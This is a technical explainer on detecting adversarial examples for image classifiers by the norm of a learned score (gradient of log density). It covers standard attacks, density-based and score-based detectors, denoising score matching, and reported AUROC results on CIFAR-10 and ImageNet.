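# Detecting adversarial examples with the score, the gradient of log density, and why one score per image is unreliable

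## Adversarial examples, probability density and the score

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In the standard case, the classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered images before they reach it. Some of these detectors use the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of natural (unaltered) images. At any image, the score is a vector that points towards more probable images. Work from 2021 onwards used the length of this vector as a sign that an image had been altered. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, then argued that one score per image is too unstable for detection,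 and averaged many scores instead.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. Pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had recognised correctly were changed so that it labelled them ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, for pixel values from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% right after random noise had made the digits hardly readable, but chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero, so the size of the change does not explain the errors.

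Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of this. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values shifts by a small amount ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 4/255 the sum moves by about 48m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by less than m. Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were linear enough for the same thing to happen. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, report an objection by Tanay and Griffin, who built classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin instead blamed class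 boundaries that run close to the data at a slight tilt. Whatever the cause, the weakness has lasted, and it is the subject of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

An attacker works within a perturbation budget, ε, which is usually measured in one of two ways. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. Images normally store each value in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a max-norm budget of 4/255 allows every value to move by up to four steps. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 4/255 is much smaller under the Euclidean norm than under the max norm. Moving all 3,072 values by four steps gives a Euclidean length of about 0.87, whereas a Euclidean length of 4/255, spread evenly, moves each value by 0.07 of a step, which rounding would remove.

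Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, the number that training pushes down and that is high when the answer is wrong. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe five that recur throughout work on detection:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel value by the full budget in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient.
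- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes several smaller steps of this kind and trims the result back to the budget after each one.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, is BIM from a random starting point within the budget.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, runs an optimiser on an objective designed to produce a wrong label with as small a change as possible.
- AutoAttack bundles four attacks, three with full access to the classifier and one without.

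These attacks differ a good deal in strength. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) ran several of them with a max-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their classifier was right on 92% of unaltered test images and on 87% after random noise of the same size. FGSM cut accuracy to 15%, and both BIM and CW cut it to zero.

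### Detecting an attack and classifying despite it

A robust classifier gives the right label to an attacked image. A detector's task looks easier, since it only has to detect the attack and withhold an answer. Even that can be useful in semi-autonomous systems, the case Metzen and colleagues had in mind, where an alarm could switch off autonomous operation, call in a human, and warn that someone may be manipulating the system. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a classifier on adversarial examples lowers its accuracy on ordinary images and takes a lot of computation, and that cleaning every image before classification also lowers accuracy, while a detector leaves the classifier's performance on natural images almost unchanged.

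*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. A detector counts as robust on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the original and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Given an image altered by at most ε/2, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of that image for an input the detector accepts, and returns the label the detector gives it. The search always succeeds because the original is within reach. The label is correct because any input the search finds lies within ε of the original, where the detector never accepts an image under a wrong label.

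Nobody could run this classifier, because the search is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr uses it to judge whether detection claims are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence so far suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is therefore as surprising as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255, for which the best known figure at the time was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art.

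The theorem applies only to claims about every change within the budget. Most detection experiments measure how well a detector recognises the altered images that a particular attack produced, which is a much weaker test. Near-perfect results on such a test do not contradict Tramèr, but they don't establish robustness in Tramèr's sense either.

### Density as a first detector

A probability density p(x) assigns a number to every possible image x. It is high where images of the relevant kind are common and low where they are rare, and its total over all possible images is one. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. Song and colleagues later gave a reason to take this idea seriously. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others, so the cause may lie partly in the image. If the classifiers all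 learned from the same kind of data, and that data has almost nothing near the altered image, they could all misclassify it.

To check, they trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. A PixelCNN predicts each colour value from the values before it, in reading order, and multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. The model had no information about the attacks or the classifier under attack, but it still gave the altered images systematically lower probabilities than clean ones when the attacks could change each colour value by at most about 3% of its range.

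They turned this into a detector with a permutation test, which ranks a new image's density among those of the N training images. If T training images have a density no higher than the new image's, the p-value is p = (T + 1)/(N + 1). With T = 499 and N = 50,000, p is about 0.01. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is equally likely, so the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of clean test images were nearly uniform. Those of FGSM and BIM images clustered near zero, and those of CW images deviated from uniform less, but still noticeably.

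Song and colleagues also found that random noise pushed images into the low-density region but barely hurt the classifier, which limits what density can do. They argue that this tolerance of noise is a property of common classifiers, not of the data. As a counterexample, they construct a classifier that guesses at random whenever the density is too low. They calculate that it would classify about 90.6% of clean images correctly and about 11% of noisy ones. Their argument is fair, but a detector protects a particular classifier, and a noisy image may be harmless to that classifier.

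The PixelCNN also made it easy to detect changes that lower an image's probability, but not changes that raise it. The ranking test misses the second kind because an unusually probable image gets a high p-value and passes. Song and colleagues in effect demonstrated this with PixelDefend, whose main purpose is to repair images by nudging each pixel towards values that are likely under the PixelCNN. After the repair, the test could barely tell CW images from normal ones. The repair restored most of the correct labels, but an attacker who could raise the density while keeping the wrong label would get past the same test.

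### False alarms, detection rate and AUROC

A detector of this sort gives each image a number for how suspicious it looks, and flags the image if that number is above a threshold. The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the share of natural images it flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

In PixelDefend, for example, Song and colleagues measured improbability in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability divided by the number of pixel values, so higher means less probable. Clean CIFAR-10 test images average about 3.0. A threshold of 4.5 would flag 175 of 10,000 clean test images, a false-alarm rate of 1.75%, and 9,874 of 10,000 images with random noise. Whether that second rate, 98.7%, is a detection rate or a false-alarm rate depends on whether noisy images count as attacks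 or as legitimate input. Zhou and colleagues likewise point out that statistical tests in general respond to any difference from the reference images that they can measure, including harmless ones.

Because the threshold can be chosen freely, papers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random natural image, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three natural images get the values 1, 2 and 4, and three adversarial ones get 3, 5 and 6, with higher values being more suspicious. The adversarial image has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

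The AUROC does not reflect how rare attacks are, which matters a lot in use. Suppose one image in a thousand is an attack, and that attacks are as visible as the noise in the example above. Out of 100,000 images, the detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags about 1,750 natural images, so roughly one flagged image in nineteen is an attack.

### From density to score

The PixelCNN's density sums to one because each of its predictions is a set of probabilities that sum to one. Most flexible models instead produce an unnormalised density q(x), which ranks images correctly but is not guaranteed to sum to one. The true density is q(x)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the sum of q over all possible images. For images with 3,072 values of 256 levels each, that sum has about 10^7398 terms. The tutorial *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* describes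 either restricting the model's design so that Z stays computable or approximating Z, which can take a lot of computation.

The score avoids the problem. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it as s(x) = ∇ log p(x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x. For an image it is a vector with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the log density changes as that value increases. Because log p(x) = log q(x) − log Z, and Z is the same number for every x, its gradient is zero and

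∇ log p(x) = ∇ log q(x).

*Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) fits a model by matching the gradient of its log density to that of the data, which avoids computing the normalizing constant.

One dimension is enough to see how it behaves. A Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ has log density −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and differentiating gives

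s(x) = −(x − μ)/σ²,

the one-dimensional case of the formula in *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026). Let x be the brightness of a single pixel, with mean 120 and standard deviation 20. At 160 the score is −40/400 = −0.1. The minus sign means that darker is more probable, and the size means that one more step of brightness lowers the density by about a tenth. At 130 the score is −0.025, at the mean it is zero, and at 100 it is +0.05, pointing up towards the mean. The spread matters as well as the distance. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20, the score at 130 would be −0.4, sixteen times as large for the same ten steps.

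The scores of all images together contain as much information as the density, because adding up the slopes along a path from one image to another gives the difference in their log densities. A single score gives only the slope at one point.

In most of statistics, as Jones points out in a blog post, "score" means the gradient with respect to a model's parameters, but here it always means the gradient with respect to the data. The score is even easier to confuse with the gradient that attacks use, because both are taken with respect to the image and have one entry per pixel value. The attack gradient is the gradient of the classifier's loss, so it depends on the classifier and the correct label, and it points towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The score depends only on the distribution of natural images, so a score-based detector can work without examples of attacks.

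The method is not guaranteed to work. For a small change δ, the log density changes by roughly s(x)·δ, the sum of the products of their entries. An attacker picks δ to raise the loss, which doesn't necessarily make that sum negative. Song and colleagues found empirically that attacks tend to lower the density, but their model's gradients were unreliable. When they followed those gradients to make altered images more probable, most attempts made the images less probable. A detector that relies on the gradient needs a better estimate of it, from a network that learns the score directly from natural images.

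## Estimating the score with a neural network

A model can estimate a density roughly correctly everywhere and still have poor gradients, because a small ripple in a curve barely changes its height but can reverse its slope. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) makes a similar argument for training a network to estimate the score directly. This score network takes an image and outputs an estimate of the score at that image.

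### Why training starts with added noise

The natural training goal is a small squared difference between the network's output s(x) and the true score, averaged over natural images. Nobody knows the true score, but Hyvärinen's score matching has an equivalent goal that does without it:

minimise the average of ½‖s(x)‖² + Σᵢ ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ.

The sum adds up how fast each output entry changes with its own input pixel value. Computing it exactly takes roughly one extra pass through the network per pixel value, or 3,072 passes for a small colour image, which is far too slow for training.

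A second problem is that natural images may fill only a thin part of the space of all images, like a sheet of paper in a room. If so, the density away from the sheet is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so there is no score in the directions that lead off the sheet. Song and Ermon show the effect on CIFAR-10 in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, using a variant of score matching that approximates the slow sum with random projections. When they trained on unaltered images, the loss first fell and then fluctuated irregularly. It converged once they added barely visible Gaussian noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

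Denoising score matching makes the added noise part of the method and gets rid of the slow sum too. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a natural image x and draw Gaussian noise z with standard deviation 1 for each pixel value.
2. Form the noisy image y = x + σz, where σ is the noise level.
3. Adjust the network so that its output for y comes closer to (x − y)/σ², which equals −z/σ.

The training target is the clean image minus the noisy image, divided by the noise variance. It is easy to compute because the training program generated the noise.

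The network sees only y, and many different clean images could have produced the same y. Under a squared-error loss, the best output is therefore the average of the targets that go with y:

s*(y) = (E[x | y] − y)/σ²,

where E[x | y] is the average clean image given the noisy one. Suppose σ is 0.1 and a noisy pixel has the value 0.5. If the clean value behind it is 0.6 three times out of four and 0.4 otherwise, the targets are +10 and −10, and the best output is +5.

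This average is also the score of the noisy images. Their density is q(y) = ∫ p(x) q(y | x) dx, where q(y | x) is a Gaussian centred on x, and the gradient of log q(y | x) with respect to y is (x − y)/σ². Differentiating under the integral and dividing by q(y) gives

∇ log q(y) = ∫ p(x | y) (x − y)/σ² dx = (E[x | y] − y)/σ².

*A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) gives the proof line by line. Training requires only examples drawn from the density p(x), not the density itself. However, the network learns the score of the noised distribution, which is close to the score of natural images only when σ is small.

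### The score as a denoising step

Rearranging the last equation gives an identity known as Tweedie's formula:

E[x | y] = y + σ² · s(y).

The left side is the denoised estimate with the smallest mean squared error. It equals the noisy image plus the noise variance times the score at that image.

For data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise with σ = 0.5, the noisy values have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. At an observation of 1.5 the score is −1.5/1.25 = −1.2, and the denoised guess is 1.5 + 0.25 × (−1.2) = 1.2. The score of the noise-free distribution at the same point is −1.5, so the noise reduces the score's magnitude by a fifth.

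Taking lengths on both sides gives

‖s(y)‖ = ‖E[x | y] − y‖/σ².

The score norm is the size of the correction that an ideal denoiser would make, divided by the noise variance. A detector that thresholds the score norm at one noise level therefore flags the images that the denoiser would change most. Such a detector could plausibly catch attacks, because a denoiser trained on natural images may treat the attack's pattern as noise. But it should also flag grainy photographs and miss attacks that look like real detail.

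The score's norm is also a poor measure of density. In *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a large score means the density is changing steeply, not that it is low. If the data form two equal clusters around −3 and +3, the score at 0 is zero although hardly any data lie there. Given an input of 0, the denoiser averages the two clusters and returns 0. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains, the same averaging makes denoised images blurry at high noise levels, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy image.

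### One network for many noise levels

Adding more noise makes the score easier to learn but changes the distribution more. Song and Ermon therefore trained a noise-conditional score network, which takes the noise level as a second input and learns the scores for all levels together. They used ten levels from 1 down to 0.01, each about 0.6 times the one before. To generate an image, they started from random values and repeatedly moved them along the score, with some random noise added, going from the highest noise level to the lowest.

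The norm of such a network's output varies greatly with the noise level. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (Song and Ermon, 2020) explains this with a dataset of one image. At noise level σ, a noisy copy lies about σ√D from the image, where D is the number of pixel values. The norm of the score is this distance divided by σ², or about √D/σ. For D = 3,072, that is 55 at σ = 1 and about 5,500 at σ = 0.01. Networks trained on real images approximately follow the same rule. The lowest noise levels would dominate an unweighted training loss, so the usual loss multiplies each level's squared error by σ².

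Song and Ermon then built the rule into their network, which computes one vector from the image alone and divides it by σ. Yoon and colleagues adopted the same design for their defence. If a detector using this design feeds in the image without adding noise, changing the stated noise level multiplies the norm of every image's score by the same factor, without changing how the images rank. The noise level can therefore affect detection only if the detector adds the noise.

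Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, are score networks in a slightly different form. In the standard version, a fixed process shrinks the image a little and adds a little noise, typically over 1,000 steps, until only noise remains. The step number t, called the timestep, plays the part of the noise level. At timestep t the noisy image is

x_t = γ_t x + σ_t z, with γ_t² + σ_t² = 1.

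The network usually learns to predict the noise z. Since the gradient of log q(x_t | x) is −z/σ_t, the score is minus the predicted noise divided by σ_t. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song et al., 2020) showed that the usual training objective is a weighted sum of denoising score matching losses, and that the only information about the data needed to reverse the noising process is the score at each timestep. Generating one image this way can take 1,000 passes through the network, but computing one score takes a single pass.

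All of this requires Gaussian noise. *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian* (2026) derives counterparts of the identity for a wider class of diffusion models, but the detectors described here use Gaussian noise.

### How scaling changes the numbers

Different software may express the same network output as a score, as predicted noise or as a change to the image. The table shows all three for the example above, where σ = 0.5 and the observation is 1.5. The last column gives the typical size of each for inputs that really contain noise of level σ.

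| Quantity | In terms of the score s | Value in the example | Typical size as σ changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | s | −1.2 | falls as 1/σ |
| Predicted noise | −σs | 0.6 | roughly constant |
| Change made by the denoiser | σ²s | −0.3 | grows with σ |

At a fixed noise level, all three rank images identically, so the choice doesn't affect the AUROC. The choice matters a lot when summing over several noise levels, because a sum of raw scores comes mostly from the smallest noise level, while a sum of predicted noises gives the levels about equal weight.

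The score also depends on the units of the pixel values. Rescaling them from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 halves every entry of the score. Diffusion models shrink the image by multiplying it by γ_t, which divides the score by γ_t, compared with an unshrunk image at the same ratio of noise to image. This makes little difference at early timesteps, where γ_t is close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues plotted score norms against timestep, dividing each norm by the largest one at its timestep to account for the differences between levels. Readers can therefore use the curves to compare images at the same timestep, but not to see how the norm itself changes between timesteps.

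In *SCOPED*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) used a related quantity, the squared score norm divided by the curvature of the log density, and found that its raw values are also not comparable across datasets, noise levels or models. They therefore compute it for many natural inputs, fit a smooth density to the results, and flag a new input if its value is improbable under that fit. Anyone who sets a threshold for the plain score norm needs a similar calibration, and has to redo it after changing the network or the noise level.

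### Which network, which noise level, and which input

A detector can use a public diffusion model or its own score network. Zhang and colleagues downloaded two public models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for 256-by-256-pixel images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ImageNet model is unconditional, which means it doesn't take a label as input. This suits detection, where the label may be wrong. They ran their experiments on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

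Yoon and colleagues instead used a noise-conditional network trained for their purification method. Using a public model saves most of the computation, but its training data define what counts as natural. A hospital that checks X-rays with a model trained on everyday photographs would measure the wrong distribution. Barkley and colleagues report that training data strongly affect how well their statistic separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

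The noise level determines how much detail survives. Zhang and colleagues used timestep 5 on CIFAR-10 and timestep 20 on ImageNet for their single-score detector. With the linear schedule common in these models, timestep 5 of 1,000 corresponds to σ of about 0.027 and timestep 20 to about 0.077, for pixel values from −1 to 1. A perturbation budget of 4/255 is about 0.031 on that scale, so at timestep 5 the network is trained on noise about as large as the attack.

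Results are less trustworthy when the designer picks the noise level by trying many on attacked images and keeping the best, because this gives the detector information about those attacks. Barkley and colleagues avoid this by using only natural data to choose levels. For images, they use timestep 1, which keeps fine detail, and timestep 300, which keeps mainly coarse structure, and take the more suspicious of the two results.

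The last choice is whether to add the kind of noise used in training. Zhang and colleagues' single-score detector adds none and feeds the network the raw image with a timestep. This makes the output repeatable, but the input is unlike anything from training. At σ = 0.027, a noisy CIFAR-10 training image lies at a Euclidean distance of about 1.5 from its clean original, varying by only about 0.02, whereas a raw natural image lies at distance zero. Moving every pixel value by 4/255 produces a distance of about 1.7, close to that of the training noise. This may partly explain why the raw-image version works at all, since the network is trained to estimate noise of a certain size and may detect about that much in an attacked image but much less in a natural one.

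Adding noise to an image makes it more closely resemble the network's training data, but also hides part of the evidence of an attack. Yoon and colleagues add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 before they clean an image, and they want both effects because both help with cleaning. A detector also needs inputs that resemble the training data, but the noise must not hide too much of the attack. The noise also makes the detector's output random, which is one reason to average over many noised copies.

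### Where the estimate is poor

At very small noise levels, the training targets vary widely. Each entry of the target is −z/σ, so at σ = 0.01 it has a standard deviation of 100, and the network has to learn a much steadier average from these targets. The division by σ² also magnifies errors. If the denoised value of a pixel is off by 0.001, the score entry is off by 0.1 at σ = 0.1 and by 10 at σ = 0.01. If natural images lie on a thin surface, the score also has no finite limit as the noise vanishes.

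Regions with little training data are a more serious problem for detection. The loss is an average over noisy versions of natural images, so errors where these images rarely fall barely increase it. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* demonstrates this with points in a plane, four fifths of them scattered around (5, 5) and one fifth around (−5, −5). The learned score was reliable only close to the two centres. If adversarial examples lie in low-density regions, as the first detectors assumed, a detector relies on its network's estimates where there was the least training data.

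Larger noise helps because it spreads the training images over a wider area. In the same work, a network trained only at σ = 0.01 failed to generate reasonable pictures, which Song and Ermon attribute to a lack of information about the score in low-density regions. But larger noise also blurs the difference the detector is meant to find, so it cannot solve the problem alone.

Such errors are hard to detect from the training loss. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) write the noise-prediction loss as σ² times the mean squared error of the score, plus a constant that does not depend on the network. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.5, that constant is 0.8, so a perfect network has a loss of 0.8. A network with a loss of 0.81 has a mean squared score error of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. For real images the constant is unknown, and even when the average error is small, the error can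 be large in regions where training samples are rare.

Hoang and colleagues are particularly concerned that a learned score can be zero at points where the true score is not. A defence that moves an image along the score until the score vanishes may stop at such a point. A detector based on the score norm would classify an attacked image there as natural.

### Reading a score off a classifier

It is also possible to get a score without a separate score network. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into class probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by their sum. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use the sum itself as an unnormalised density:

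p(x) = (1/Z) Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

An energy-based model is one that defines a density as exp(−E(x))/Z, for some function E called the energy. Here the energy is minus the logarithm of the sum. The constant Z drops out of the gradient as before, which leaves

∇ log p(x) = Σₖ p(k | x) ∇fₖ(x),

the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. One backward pass through the classifier computes it.

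Ordinary training does not make this density meaningful. Logits of 2 and 1 give class probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 12 and 11, but the second pair makes the image about 22,000 times as probable. The standard training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change it, and that amount can vary from image to image. Any such variation adds a gradient to the score that training does not tie to the distribution of natural images.

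Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the classifier both to predict labels and to give natural images a high density. The second task requires samples from the model at every training step. They drew these with noisy gradient steps, using a shortcut that reduced computation but made training less stable. On CIFAR-10 their model reached 92.9% accuracy, against 95.8% for the standard classifier. Most of that drop came from removing batch normalisation, a common training aid, which by itself lowered accuracy to 93.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, joint training lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 72.2%.

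They also proposed using the norm of this gradient to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and with energy-based models it worked much better than the density. Sharing a network with the classifier is a drawback for detecting adversarial examples, because the attacker already computes gradients through the classifier and the detector's score would come from the same logits. A separately trained score network at least does not have the particular errors that the attack exploits.

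## Flagging an image by the length of its score

The simplest detector built on a score network runs the image through the network once, computes the Euclidean length of the output, and flags the image if this score norm exceeds a threshold. The designer sets the threshold using only natural images. If flagging 1% of them is acceptable, the threshold is the 99th percentile of their score norms.

The threshold should be set on natural images that the score network was not trained on. *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the length of the predicted noise to infer whether an image was in a diffusion model's training set. The density implied by such a network tends to peak near each training image, and the gradient is zero at a peak, so training images get unusually short scores. A threshold set on them would be too low, so the detector would flag more than 1% of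 new natural images.

Setting the threshold with more natural images also makes the false-alarm rate more predictable. With 500 images, only five lie above a 1% threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.6% or 1.4%. With 10,000 images, the typical error falls to about 0.1 percentage points.

### Why an attack might lengthen the score

A denoiser may mistake an attack for noise, which would lengthen the score. Grathwohl and colleagues gave another reason to expect long scores from unusual images, based on probability mass. The probability of drawing an image from a region depends on both the density there and the region's size, so a point with high density can still be almost impossible to draw if the density is high only in a tiny area around it. Real samples nearly always come from the "typical set", the region that holds most of the total probability. If a point has a high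 density but lies outside this set, the density around it should drop quickly, so the gradient should be large. Grathwohl and colleagues' measure, approximate mass, is minus the norm of the gradient of the log density, and low values are suspicious.

If the argument holds, the score norm can catch some images that a density test misses, because a density test passes any image that is unusually probable. But it catches them only on the slopes of narrow peaks. Samples from a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each lie about 55 from the mean, and their score norm is also about 55. At the mean, the density is highest and the score is zero, so the detector would treat the mean as the most natural point, although samples almost never fall near it. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes that the typical-set explanation has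 drawn criticism but that the measure does well on several benchmarks.

Grathwohl and colleagues tested the length of the score, or gradient norm, on out-of-distribution images, using models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for the density, then for the gradient norm. The joint model is their classifier, which they also trained to model the density. Glow is a model that can compute its density exactly.

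| Model | House numbers | Blended CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.67 → 0.83 | 0.65 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Earlier energy-based model | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| Glow | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.51 → 0.27 | 0.55 → 0.46 | 0.57 → 0.29 |

The gradient norm beat the density on all four datasets for the joint model, but on only two for the earlier energy-based model. With Glow it was unreliable. One AUROC was 0.27, which means the natural images usually had the longer gradients. Reversing the rule would improve that result but ruin the one on house numbers. Grathwohl and colleagues report that for models like Glow the measure is negatively correlated with the density and that neither is dependable.

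They don't explain the difference, but it plausibly comes from how the models are trained. Their energy-based models generate samples during training by following the gradient, so a bad gradient produces bad samples, which training then corrects. Glow is trained only to maximize the density at the training images, which constrains the gradient much less. A score network learns the gradient directly, so it should be closer to the energy-based models in this respect.

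More recently, *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) reported a similar result using the gradient norm of an energy-based model to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers and photographs of textures. The average AUROC was 0.763, higher than for the other methods it lists. These results are only weak evidence of how well the gradient norm detects attacks, because a picture of a house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in content, whereas an attacked photograph has the same content with a faint added pattern.

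### Score norms in a purification defence

Yoon and colleagues used the idea to detect attacks in 2021, as an addition to a method for cleaning images. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, moves it along the score in several steps, and classifies the result. It averages the classifier's outputs over ten runs. The noise masks the attack but also hides details the classifier needs. With σ = 0.25, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.80% to 86.14%.

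To avoid this loss, they wanted to add the full noise only to images that seemed to be attacked. They plotted histograms of the score norm for natural images, for attacked images, and for both after one cleaning step. For most attacks, the attacked images usually had larger score norms than the natural ones. They set the threshold at 25, adding noise with σ = 0.25 to flagged images and σ = 0.05 to all others. They did not report an AUROC or a false-alarm rate.

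Clean accuracy rose from 86.14% to 95.74%, while robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) barely changed, from 70.01% to 69.85%. The attack had a max-norm budget of 8/255 and was designed for defences that process the image before classifying it. It computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, averages that gradient over several draws of the noise, and applies it to the original image as if cleaning had changed nothing.

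Judging by the robust accuracy, the detector probably missed very few of these attacked images. When Yoon and colleagues gave every image the light noise, accuracy under the same kind of attack was only 6.08%. If accuracy on missed images was about that low, missing 1% of the attacked images would have lowered the robust accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, but the actual drop was 0.16.

The combined method's accuracy on clean images is harder to explain. It was 95.74%, almost that of the undefended classifier. Light noise on every image had given 93.35%, and heavier noise on some of the images should have lowered that further. The cleaning settings may have differed between the two tests.

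Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on images with ordinary defects such as noise, blur and fog. Compared with heavy noise for every image, using the detector raised average accuracy from 77.45% to 78.96%, but the effect depended on the defect:

- On images with Gaussian noise, accuracy was practically the same (84.86% against 84.87%), which suggests that the detector flagged nearly all of them. In this network's units, an image with Gaussian noise should have a score norm of about 55, more than twice the threshold.
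- On weather effects such as fog and snow, accuracy rose from 77.98% to 84.34%.
- On blurred images, accuracy fell from 75.52% to 71.76%. Blur removes fine detail, so these images probably had short scores and got only the light noise, although the heavy noise would have helped.

The detector therefore responds to graininess whether or not anyone added it deliberately. This does little harm in this defence, because the classifier needs help with noisy images anyway.

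### Attacks that also shorten the score

In the histograms, images from two "joint" attacks did not show the usual increase in score norm. Yoon and colleagues designed these attacks to fool the classifier and the cleaning method together. One of them combines the sign of the loss gradient with the sign of the score, in equal parts. The pixel value changes by the full step of 2/255 where the two signs agree and stays the same where they disagree. The attack thus makes only changes that should both raise the loss and make the image more probable.

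This restriction weakened the attack only slightly. Against the defence that gives every image heavy noise, the joint attack left 70.61% accuracy, compared with 70.01% for the ordinary attack. But the 69.85% reported for the version with a detector comes from the ordinary attack, which isn't designed to shorten the score. A joint attack would probably get many images past the detector, and they would then receive only the light noise, which had offered little protection. The 69.85% therefore probably overstates accuracy against an attacker who knows about the detector. Separately, later re-evaluations lowered the figures for the cleaning method itself.

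### How well the score norm ranks images

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on its own as a baseline for their averaged score, and called it S-N. They computed each AUROC from 500 natural and 500 attacked images. Iterative attacks ran for five steps.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, S-N detected adversarial examples almost perfectly. Its AUROC was at least 0.996 for every max-norm attack, and the lowest of the twelve results was 0.967, for the Euclidean version of BIM. At half that budget, its AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

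On ImageNet the same detector did much worse. At 4/255 the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, and at 1/255 from 0.52 to 0.57, which is little better than guessing. The weakest attacks still leave evidence that other methods can use, since three older detectors, which examine the classifier's internal features and learn from examples of attacks, scored between 0.73 and 0.88 at 1/255.

The results for individual ImageNet attacks suggest what S-N responds to:

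| Attack on ImageNet, budget 4/255 | AUROC of S-N |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.983 |
| AutoAttack | 0.915 |
| PGD | 0.897 |
| BIM | 0.721 |
| BIM, Euclidean budget | 0.676 |

FGSM, which uses the full budget on every pixel value, is the easiest to detect. BIM's smaller steps can partly cancel, so it tends to change the image less. The AUROC for PGD is 0.18 higher than for BIM, probably because PGD's random start leaves some noise in the image, which a denoiser is good at finding. If this explanation is right, an attacker can avoid much of the detection by leaving out the random start.

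Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak ImageNet results to the norm, which keeps the length of the score and discards its direction. The variety of natural images probably matters too. A denoiser changes a photograph of gravel far more than one of a clear sky, and the effect of a small attack has to be distinguished from that variation.

S-N did have an advantage when the attacks came from a different classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained the older detectors on attacks against one network and tested them on attacks against another. On BIM images, the AUROC of two of these detectors fell from 0.98 to below 0.77, and that of a third fell to 0.58. S-N, whose score network has no connection to either classifier, stayed at 0.72.

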